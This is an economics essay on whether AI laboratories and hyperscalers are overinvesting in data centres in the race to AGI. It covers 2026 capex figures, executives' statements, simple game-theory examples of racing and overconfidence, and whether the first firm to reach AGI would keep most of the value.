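# Winner-take-all expectations and overinvestment in the commercial race to AGI

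## How much are AI firms spending, and when is it too much?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. It has no agreed test, and companies define it differently. Several of the world's largest firms are trying to build it, and they are spending far more on data centres and chips than they currently earn from AI. One possible reason is a winner-take-all expectation, the belief that the first firm to reach AGI will collect all the profits from it. In a milder version, winner-take-most, the leader collects a much larger share than its lead in quality would suggest. A firm that believes this has good reason to spend heavily rather than come second. If every rival reasons the same way, together they may spend too much, which economists call overinvestment.

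The race involves two kinds of company, AI laboratories and hyperscalers. An AI laboratory is a firm whose main business is building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres for itself and for customers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta (Facebook's owner) and Oracle. The groups overlap, since Alphabet and Meta also build frontier models. The laboratories mainly rent computing capacity, known as "compute", while the hyperscalers buy most of the chips and build the data centres.

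Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Accountants spread its cost over the years the assets are in use, whereas they deduct wages and electricity from profit immediately. Free cash flow is the cash a firm generates from its operations minus its capex. When it is negative, the firm has to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

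### What the hyperscalers spend

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026. That was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and, coincidentally, also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion.

| Firm | Capex, July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance as of January | 2026 guidance as of October |
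|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Together | $210.2bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The four firms had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, the forecasts they gave investors, they need to spend another $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third.

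The figures for 2025 are rougher. Amazon spent $128 billion, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In October 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91 to $93 billion that year (Stocktwits, *Alphabet Crushes Q3*, 2025). Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, wrote that if Meta spent about $140 billion in 2026, that would be almost double its 2025 figure, which implies a little over $70 billion for 2025 (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). Otto also puts capex on technology infrastructure as a whole at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is higher than the four firms' own guidance, so it probably includes other companies, and the 2025 total is only an approximate guide to what these four spent.

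The companies have so far given no figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion, and Otto's wider total is $1.2 trillion.

These figures are not fully comparable. Amazon reports $75.9 billion in cash spending for the third quarter, while Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion adds finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's $220 billion guidance is on the cash basis and also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's spending. Microsoft's fiscal year begins in July, so its first fiscal quarter is the third calendar quarter. Meta owns only a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas,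 which should cost a combined $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Most of that construction may never enter Meta's capex, although the data centres are being built for Meta.

Higher spending guidance also doesn't always mean more computers. When Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the year's guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, he mainly attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory chips. Microsoft cut its guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, so the cut is poor evidence that the company had become less willing to invest.

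Capex also excludes purchases that firms have committed to but not yet received. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together, these are more than five times Alphabet's capex for 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that the commitments extend past 2031.

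### What AI earns the cloud companies

Hyperscalers' AI income is most visible in their cloud divisions, which rent out computing over the internet. The big three are all growing fast for their size. AWS sales rose 39.3% in the year to the third quarter, to an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $184 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion for the quarter, and *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) puts its operating income at $11.1 billion, three times that of a year earlier.

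Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. A cloud company's backlog is the value of contracts for services it has yet to deliver. AWS's backlog was $578 billion, more than double the level of a year before, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's call with analysts. That is about three years of revenue at the present rate. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, when its quarterly revenue was half what it is now. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that demand for capacity still exceeds supply, and Jassy said that customers take up AI chips almost as fast as Amazon can install them.

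None of this measures AI revenue, because a cloud division also sells ordinary storage, databases and web hosting, and the companies seldom report AI revenue separately. Microsoft has come closest. Its AI business had reached a run rate of $37 billion by early 2026, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Alphabet Reports Record $100+ Billion Quarterly Revenue with 34% Cloud Growth*. Even separate figures would leave something out, because Jassy reports that customers who buy AI services go on to buy more of everything else. One could defend either counting those extra sales as AI revenue or excluding them.

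AI's contribution to revenue is even harder to measure outside the cloud. Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with the growth in Google searches, and Google Services, the division that contains search, took in $96.3 billion in the quarter. Meta's total revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion. AI accounts for some of both sums, but nobody can observe what the companies would have earned without it. Comparing capex with sales of AI products therefore understates the return, while comparing it with total revenue overstates the return by far more.

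Adding up AI firms' revenues can also count the same money twice. When a business pays Anthropic to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Google for the computers that run Claude, the same dollar can appear in both firms' revenue. Backlogs can overstate customer demand too. Anthropic alone has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, so part of the backlog depends on a young company finding customers of its own. Profits can mislead as well. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains from outside its operations. Those gains came mostly from its investments in Anthropic, not from selling anything.

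### What the laboratories earn and owe

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to demand for its new software.

Reports of OpenAI's losses vary, mostly because they measure different things. Its third-quarter loss is reported as both $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The lower figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Its 2025 loss is reported as both $21 billion and $38.5 billion. The lower figure is $34 billion of spending less $13 billion of revenue, and the higher one adds about $17.5 billion that arose outside day-to-day operations, according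 to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), which draws on the audited accounts.

Anthropic's finances are better documented, because the company had to file a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) updated the figures to the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million, chiefly because Anthropic had hired $5 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and had taken a $2 billion charge for matching charitable donations. The net loss was $23.3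 billion, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of it to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full value of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic outsells OpenAI by exactly 70%.

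Both laboratories have promised to spend far more on compute than they currently earn. OpenAI has commitments of $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If most of that is still unspent, it averages more than $180 billion a year, while OpenAI's sales at the end of September were running at about $50 billion a year. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow enough to cover this spending. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027.

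Anthropic's total is higher, at about $895 billion, but Rijo describes it as covering the next two decades. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, which is less than the company already takes in. But the payments may not be spread evenly, and most of the commitments appear to be binding. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value. Most of its customers, however, pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had only $10.8 billion of revenue under contract in June.

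The laboratories hardly appear in capex tables because hyperscalers pay for the construction needed to meet the laboratories' demand. Tully reports that Anthropic's own capex in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, on revenue of $16.3 billion.

### Paying first and earning later

The two laboratories together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly an eighth of what the four hyperscalers spent on capex. That gap alone is very weak evidence of overinvestment, because a data centre costs money before it earns any. Even so, people who argue that AI firms are overinvesting usually cite gaps like it.

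Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, takes a year to build, and then earns $30 million a year after running costs for six years. It earns $180 million in total, which makes it a good investment at ordinary interest rates. If a firm builds one in the first year and doubles the number each year, it builds eight in the fourth. That year it spends $800 million and earns $210 million from the seven it has already finished. The firm has spent more than it earned in every year, even though each data centre will pay for itself.

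If the chips became obsolete after three years of use instead of six, each data centre would bring in only $90 million and lose money. The accounts for the first four years would look the same, because the oldest data centre would still be earning in year four. Fast growth, while it lasts, hides whether the data centres will be profitable.

Whether the spending is too much depends on how long the equipment keeps earning money and what price its output sells for. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, to which it generally assigns useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of between seven and 40 years. These lives are forecasts, and the accounts cannot show whether a chip bought in 2026 will still be worth running in 2032. The evidence on prices is mixed. Anthropic earned about $2.08 for every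 dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. But the company estimates that price cuts and discounts then reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

### Three meanings of "too much"

People who say that AI firms are spending too much may mean any of three things. The first is a loss in hindsight, where an investment returns less than it cost, whether or not it was a sensible bet at the time. The second is joint overinvestment, where rivals together spend more than would maximise their combined profit. The third is social overinvestment, where they spend more than would be best for everyone, including customers and bystanders. Each can occur without the others.

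Suppose two firms can each build a data centre in the same region for $60 million. If only one builds, it takes in $100 million over the life of the building, and customers get a service worth $20 million more to them than they pay. If both build, competition lowers prices and each firm takes in $65 million. Customers use more of the service at the lower prices, and it is worth $90 million more to them than they pay.

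| $ million | One firm builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 120 |
| Revenue | 100 | 130 |
| Firms' combined profit | 40 | 10 |
| Customers' gain | 20 | 90 |
| Total gain | 60 | 100 |

Both firms will build, because each makes money by building whatever the other does. A makes $40 million if it builds alone, $5 million if B builds too, and nothing if it holds back. B faces the same choice. Neither firm loses money, so there is no loss in hindsight. But there is joint overinvestment, because their combined profit is $10 million when both build, down from $40 million when only one does. There is no social overinvestment, because customers gain more than the firms give up.

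Suppose each data centre also does $50 million of harm to its neighbours, through noise and dirty air from its generators. The total gain is now $10 million with one data centre and zero with two. The second is now a social overinvestment, even though neither firm's accounts have changed.

A loss in hindsight can occur by itself, without B or the neighbours. If A's $100 million is the average of two equally likely outcomes, $180 million and $20 million, building is a good bet, with an expected profit of $40 million, but half the time A loses $40 million. No rival pushed A to build, and A would be right to make the same bet again.

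Widespread write-offs at the AI companies would therefore show that the spending lost money in hindsight, but they would leave the other two questions open. Healthy profits would leave them open too. A and B both made money, even though racing cost them three quarters of what they could have earned together.

### The company with no rivals

Judging whether AI firms are jointly overinvesting requires a benchmark. Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, by David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm, offers a convenient one, the pace at which a company would build data centres if it had no competitors and AI were certain to matter as much as the internet did. "You would take your time," Cahn writes. The company would wait for some revenue, see how the liquid cooling performs, put new power stations in the right places, and avoid committing itself years ahead to designs that the next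 generation of models might make obsolete.

The sole company works as a benchmark because it bears all the consequences of what it builds. In the example above, a single owner of both sites would build only one data centre, since the second adds $30 million of revenue and costs $60 million. Firm B builds the second anyway because it earns $65 million from it, most of which is revenue taken from A. The difference between what the rivals spend and what a sole owner would spend is the amount due to rivalry.

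Cahn concludes that the argument over capex is about speed rather than magnitude. One can believe that the world will eventually need all of these data centres and still think that firms are building them too soon. Expecting rapid progress even strengthens the case for waiting, since faster progress makes today's equipment obsolete sooner. In his account, firms don't wait because Microsoft, Amazon and Google each respond to the others' spending increases, and because land, power and labour are so scarce that a firm that hesitates would lose them to someone else.

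Cahn wrote when the entire cloud market was worth about $250 billion a year. AWS alone now has annualized revenue of $184 billion, and that growth affects how long a company without rivals would wait to build. If a set of chips costs $100 million today and equally good ones will cost $70 million next year, the company saves $30 million by waiting but gives up whatever the chips would have earned in the meantime. It should wait if they would have earned $25 million and build now if they would have earned $40 million. Customers now take capacity as fast as Amazon can install it, so the higher figure is more plausible than it was when Cahn wrote. Memory chips have also become more expensive since then, which weakens the case for waiting. But some of that increase may come from AI firms bidding against each other, and a sole buyer wouldn't face that competition.

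Jassy came close to answering Cahn directly when he told analysts in October that it might be more convenient if the opportunity arrived over 25 years and Amazon could spread its capex over the same period, "but that's not the world that we live in". He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, which would be just as strong a reason to invest if Amazon had no rivals. On the same call, he also said that Amazon must invest to keep its lead, a reason that depends on competition.

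The benchmark measures only the firms' interests. A sole AI company would build slowly, partly for engineering reasons and partly because scarce capacity keeps prices high, and customers would pay those higher prices. In the example, the single owner's restraint leaves customers $70 million worse off. Cahn expects overbuilding to subsidize start-ups, which will get cheaper access to AI models while the infrastructure companies carry the risk. His firm, Sequoia, invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in that outcome, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

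No such company exists, so no accounts show what it would build. Any estimate of the gap must depend on a model of how the rivals respond to one another and on what each thinks it would gain by coming first.

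## Do firms spend because they expect the first to reach AGI to take most of the value?

Executives rarely say in public that the first firm to reach AGI will take most of the value. The heads of Microsoft and Meta, two of the four largest spenders, have said that AI won't be winner-take-all. Executives say far more often that building too little would be worse for their companies than building too much. Expecting a winner-take-all outcome would lead to that view, but so would several other beliefs, some of them unrelated to AGI.

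### What executives have said

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, when the company's capex was about a quarter of its present level, Sundar Pichai told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Part of his reason was that Google could use spare data centres for its other products. That makes overbuilding a fairly cheap mistake, whether or not AGI arrives.

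In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said on the technology podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Lazarus (2025), in *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reports his example of a company that builds as though superintelligence, AI that outperforms human intelligence, will take five years when it is possible in three. That company would be "out of position" on what Zuckerberg expects to be the most important technology in history. He also conceded that AI investment could collapse, as railway and dot-com investment had, and that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had to keep raising money. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him limiting the argument to "a company like Meta".

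Meta made the bet a few months later. In Cheeky Pint's podcast *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to write a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the models it would pay for. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, remembered Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly pulling him aside to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg's worry in 2025 had instead been about not spending the money.

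In the same conversation, Zuckerberg argued that AI won't be winner-take-all. 华尔街见闻's *亚历山大王首次自曝：Muse Wonder搞砸了，Meta就会直接破产！* reports that he expects a great many personal superintelligences and no single dominant model. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, reports that he had also called a single superintelligence aligned with everyone "literally impossible", but that remark was about values, not profits.

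Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has been sceptical for longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled a segment of their February 2025 interview "AI won't be winner-take-all". When they spoke again that November, Nadella described a "winner's curse" for the company with the best model, because the model is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity, according to notes in RDCO's *Satya Nadella on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026).

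The heads of the two leading laboratories disagree about whether it is worse to have too much computing power or too little. Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared the AI boom to past bubbles, in which "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". But in November 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI was more at risk from having too little computing power than from having too much. He added that if OpenAI failed, other companies would continue to serve customers, which seems inconsistent with expecting only one company to matter.

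Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed the opposite risk when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of $14 billion. Amodei said that if the company trusted that trend and bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027, it would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue, according to The Decoder (2026). A one-year delay in the arrival of very powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses", would also bankrupt it, he said. Anthropic therefore bought less compute and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or betting recklessly. Anthropic's caution later left it short of capacity, and it had to hire compute on expensive short contracts.

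The most extreme remark is second-hand. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides, said in October 2025 that Google's co-founder Larry Page "apparently said internally" that he would be happy to go bankrupt rather than lose the race. Baker took this to mean that people at Google, and perhaps Meta, think they have to win to survive. He didn't say when or to whom Page had said it, or how he knew. Page no longer runs Google, though he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, still hold about half of Alphabet's votes. Baker's account is better evidence of how an investor saw Google than of what Google had decided.

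All of these people had incentives to say what they said. A chief executive who wants shareholders to accept lower cash flow will emphasize the danger of waiting. One who privately expects a monopoly has good reason to deny it to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators. The denials by Zuckerberg and Nadella are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and what their companies build, buy and sell is better evidence.

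### Three beliefs behind the fear of being late

The statements fit three different beliefs about what happens to a firm that falls behind.

| Belief | How many rivals can succeed? | When can a firm stop spending more? |
|---|---|---|
| The first firm to reach AGI takes nearly all the value | One | When it has won, or has no realistic chance |
| A few firms will dominate | Perhaps three or four | When it is safely among the leaders |
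| Being late would endanger the firm's existing business | Possibly all of them | When customers have no reason to leave |

Strictly speaking, a firm has winner-take-all expectations only if it believes the first to reach AGI will take nearly all the value. Such a firm would pay a great deal to finish first rather than a close second. A firm that expects a few companies to dominate would pay much less for that, and one defending an existing business might pay nothing.

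Zuckerberg's example of three years versus five illustrates the fear of being late. The company in it loses out because it wasn't ready, and it would lose out even if ten others were. Baker's own view is similar. He said that for a large technology company that executes badly, "IBM might be a good fate", meaning that it could survive but lose its leading position. Page's remark, if he made it, suggests he thought losing would leave Google nearly worthless. That would be an extreme fear for the existing business, but we can't infer from it how much the winner would get.

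Anthropic made the clearest prediction of a lasting lead in a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained. It wrote that the "companies" that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The plural means that even Anthropic was predicting dominance by a few firms rather than one.

### When another $200 billion pays

A firm can have a good reason to spend heavily on a race it will probably lose. What matters is how much the extra money improves its chance of winning, and how much better off it would be as the winner than as a loser. The second quantity is the prize gap. Extra spending pays if

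increase in the chance of winning × prize gap > extra cost.

If the prize gap is $4 trillion, Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars of spending breaks even if it raises the firm's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, say from 20% to 25%, because $200 billion is 5% of $4 trillion. The firm would need 20 points if the gap were $1 trillion, and only 2 if it were $10 trillion.

The gap between winning and losing can be much smaller than the prize. If winning is worth $5 trillion and coming second is worth $4 trillion, the gap is only $1 trillion, so even an enormous market gives a firm little reason to fight for first place. The gap can also be larger than the prize. If winning would bring a firm $1 trillion of new business and losing would destroy $3 trillion of its existing business, the gap is $4 trillion. A start-up with nothing to lose would face the same gap if winning were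 worth $4 trillion, so fear for an existing business can lead to as much spending as a winner-take-all expectation.

Other details change the answer by a factor of two or more. If the $4 trillion arrives five years from now and the firm wants a return of 10% a year, that sum is worth about $2.5 trillion today, and the break-even increase is 8 points. If there is only an even chance that anyone reaches AGI in that time, the firm must raise its chance of being first, if someone does, by 16 points. But if the firm could recover half its outlay by using the equipment for something else, as Pichai suggested Google could, the required increase falls to 8 points.

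Nobody knows how much $200 billion of spending improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Meta's capex is roughly doubling in 2026, and in October it released Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's laboratory that Meta calls frontier-class. The money may well have brought Meta back into contention, but we can't tell from that whether it raised Meta's chance by 1 percentage point or by 10, and the calculation depends on the difference.

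### Why every rival can expect to win

The calculation treats rivals' spending as fixed. If exactly one firm will win, the firms' chances add up to 100%, so one firm can raise its chance only by lowering another's.

Suppose four equal rivals each have a 25% chance of reaching AGI first, and winning is worth $4 trillion more than losing. One of them spends an extra $200 billion, which raises its chance to 34% and cuts the others' to 22% each. The 9 points it gains are worth $360 billion, and the 3 points each rival loses are worth $120 billion. If the other three then spend an extra $200 billion each, all four return to 25%. Together they have spent an extra $800 billion without improving any firm's chance of winning, though they might reach AGI sooner, which could be worth something to them.

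None of the four firms can safely withdraw its spending alone. Suppose that if one firm withdrew its $200 billion, it would fall from 25% to 16% while the others each rose to 28%. It would save $200 billion but lose 9 percentage points, worth $360 billion. Each firm's spending therefore makes sense given what the others spend, even though all four would prefer that none of them had started.

Overconfidence can make this worse. Suppose four firms could enter the race, competing to the end costs each one $1.2 trillion, the winner gets $4 trillion and the losers get nothing. A firm that correctly puts its chance of winning at 25% expects to receive $1 trillion on average, so it would stay out. A firm that puts its chance at 40% expects $1.6 trillion and joins. If all four think this way, their chances add up to 160%, which is impossible. Each expects to make $400 billion, but together they spend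 $4.8 trillion on a $4 trillion prize and lose $800 billion.

Firms in the race could overestimate their chances of winning even if firms on average judged them accurately. Suppose ten companies estimate their chances, some too high and some too low. Those that join will mostly be those that guessed too high, because the others will tend to stay out.

But a firm that thinks it will probably win has reason to spend another $200 billion only if the money improves its chance, and a firm that thinks it has nearly won has little left to gain. Overestimating how much the money will help, for instance by forgetting that rivals will match it, is a more expensive mistake than overestimating the chance itself. In the example, each firm expected its $200 billion to raise its chance of winning by 9 percentage points, but its chance didn't change.

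No AI company has published an estimate of its chance of reaching AGI first, so we can't check whether the estimates add up to more than 100%. Confident statements from every company don't prove that any of them is overconfident. If there is room for three leaders among four firms, each firm can put its chance of being a leader at 75% without contradicting the others. If the firms aim only to avoid being late, all of them can succeed.

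### Other reasons to spend as much

Five other explanations could account for high capex even if nobody expected AGI.

| Reason to spend | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Customers are waiting for capacity | Spending follows orders, and firms with little to rent out spend little |
| The firm is defending search, advertising or cloud | Firms with the most to lose to AI spend the most, and ease off once their products match their rivals' |
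| A founder controls the firm and likes to build | The same founder also makes huge bets outside AI |
| Managers copy one another | Firms change their plans when rivals do, even if their own orders haven't changed |
| Governments encourage it | Spending moves with tax rules and permits, and public pledges exceed budgets |

Amazon best fits the explanation that firms spend because customers are already waiting. With that much unmet demand, a company with no interest in AGI would also build. In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it would keep investing aggressively "because we see the demand", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. By early 2026, Amazon had more than $225 billion of commitments for Trainium, its own AI chip, and customers had reserved nearly all of the newest version, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*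 (2026). In July, Jassy said that even with $220 billion of capital spending, Amazon couldn't meet all the demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon and Google also supply rival AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with a strict winner-take-all belief. Both develop their own AI models, yet Amazon has signed cloud agreements with OpenAI, and Google supplies Anthropic. If the first firm to reach AGI were going to take everything, selling a rival the means to get there first would be reckless. Both companies own shares in Anthropic, so they would gain if it won, but firms that hedge in this way are not acting as if only their own victory matters.

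Having customers waiting doesn't rule out a race, however, because some of those customers are laboratories competing to reach AGI first. OpenAI has ordered computing worth many times its current annual revenue. If it ordered part of that because it expects a huge reward for being first, then that expectation is adding to spending on data centres, whose owners may not share it. We can't tell from Amazon's order book how much of the demand would remain if the laboratories stopped expecting such a reward.

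### Microsoft, Meta and Apple

Microsoft expects to spend $170 billion in 2026, even though its chief executive, Nadella, says that AI won't be winner-take-all. Its data centre designs are consistent with his view. He told Patel in November 2025 that it would be dangerous to tailor data centres to a single model, because one technical breakthrough elsewhere could make the whole network design useless. Microsoft does build for training, and RDCO notes that one of its sites has ten times the training capacity of the cluster behind GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. But Microsoft wants sites that can run any company's models, so that they will still be useful if another firm wins. A firm determined to reach AGI first would be more willing to risk tailoring a site to its own model, since that should make training faster.

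Meta's spending is harder to explain by customers waiting for its products, because the company earns its money mainly from advertising and Zuckerberg committed the $100 billion or more before he had seen the models. His control of the company is a better explanation. He owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to a Fortune headline. After the disappointing release of Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025, he "went founder mode" and concentrated on getting compute and researchers, a colleague told Big Technology. As Witman points out, he had already put tens of billions of dollars into the metaverse, a virtual world that few people wanted to use. That project was not motivated by a race to AGI. Gerut reports that Meta is now moving some of its virtual reality budget into AI, so part of the AI spending may be money Zuckerberg would otherwise have spent on the metaverse.

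It is only a small part, though, because the AI budget is much larger. And no founder controls the votes at Amazon or Microsoft, both of which spend more than Meta.

Meta may also be spending defensively. Its apps run largely on phones, where Apple sets many of the rules, and *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) presents the AI bet as a way for Meta to own the whole system. If people start to shop and send messages through an AI agent, the agent's owner will set the rules. Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in September 2026. Wallace notes that such agents could disrupt the advertising business that pays for them, so a company that only wanted to protect its advertising would hesitate to build one, though it might go ahead if it expected a rival to do so. Meta would have this reason to fear being late to a new kind of product even if AI never became as capable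 as people at most work.

On Meta's October earnings call, Zuckerberg defended the spending in ordinary commercial terms. He said Meta plans to make Muse ten times as efficient with computing within a year, and that Muse could become highly profitable within a few years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). That forecast is about a product people already use, and it could come true without Meta winning a race to AGI.

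Copying is the hardest explanation to test, because rivals in a race also raise their spending when the others do. A racing firm wants to get ahead, while a manager who copies wants to avoid being the only one who was wrong. In October 2026, all four hyperscalers planned to spend more than they had planned in January, which is consistent with both racing and copying. But memory chips had become more expensive for everyone, and the three large cloud companies were all short of capacity, so the firms might have made the same changes without looking at one another.

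Government encouragement seems to affect announcements more than budgets. A tax law passed in July 2025 lets American firms deduct the whole cost of chips in the year they buy them, instead of over several years. At a tax rate of 21%, this is worth a few dollars on every $100 of chips, far too little to explain an 84% rise in capex in one year. Politics can, however, inflate the figures that firms announce. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg pledged to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Lazarus reports that Li later explained that this covered all of Meta's American data centres and business operations, including new employees.

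Apple is as rich as any of the hyperscalers but has not tried to match their spending. Its capex in the 2025 fiscal year was just under $13 billion, roughly what Amazon expects to spend every three weeks in 2026. In January 2026, it agreed to base its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple has no large cloud business with customers waiting for AI chips, so its low spending fits the explanation that firms spend to meet demand from cloud customers. It also shows that a large technology company can resist copying the others.

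Apple may feel safer than Meta because it owns the phone. In a podcast summarized in Deciphr AI's *Gavin Baker*, Baker expected Apple to run simple AI tasks on the phone itself, where the customer has already paid for the chip, and to pass harder ones to the best model in the cloud. That plan works well if several companies sell good models and compete on price. If one company reached AGI and kept nearly all the value, Apple would have to buy from it on whatever terms it set. Apple's choice suggests that its managers don't expect a single winner.

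Apple's managers might instead believe that the winner will take everything but that Apple is too far behind to win. If they thought another $200 billion would raise Apple's chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, the expected gain would be $100 billion even with a prize gap of $10 trillion, so the spending wouldn't be worthwhile.

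## Would the first firm to reach AGI keep most of the value?

The belief that the first firm to reach AGI will take most of the value depends on four claims. One firm has to be clearly first, and its lead has to last or grow. The firm then has to turn that lead into profit, and protect that profit from competitors, tax authorities and regulators. If each claim had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be one in 16. Nobody knows the real odds, but there is some evidence on each claim.

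### Would one firm be clearly first?

AGI has no clear arrival date comparable to the filing date of a patent application. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a model could outperform people at programming well before it outperformed them at law or management. Different firms could therefore be first at different kinds of work.

The current leaders are also close together. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch's general index of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A small lead on the index doesn't show whose model will meet that standard first.

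If AI keeps improving in small steps, the first firm to meet any given definition of AGI may be only weeks ahead of the next, and customers will have little reason to care which firm got there first. A clear winner is more likely if progress comes in a sudden jump, or if the leader's AI starts to improve itself faster than its rivals' AI does.

### How a lead could grow

Self-improvement is the main reason to expect AGI to differ from earlier technologies. A laboratory can use its best model to design the next one before releasing either. Rivals who copy the product a year later will have missed a year of faster research.

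Leaders also benefit from scale, because training a model costs about the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a firm with a billion users pays $10 per user, and a firm with 100 million pays $100. That favours large firms, but a big enough market has room for several. Users also supply data about where a model fails, which helps the firm improve it.

Finally, a leader can reinvest its profits. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which revenue buys compute, compute produces better models, and better models bring in more revenue. But a firm that is behind can buy compute with investors' money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the end of 2025, its revenue still didn't cover its compute bill.

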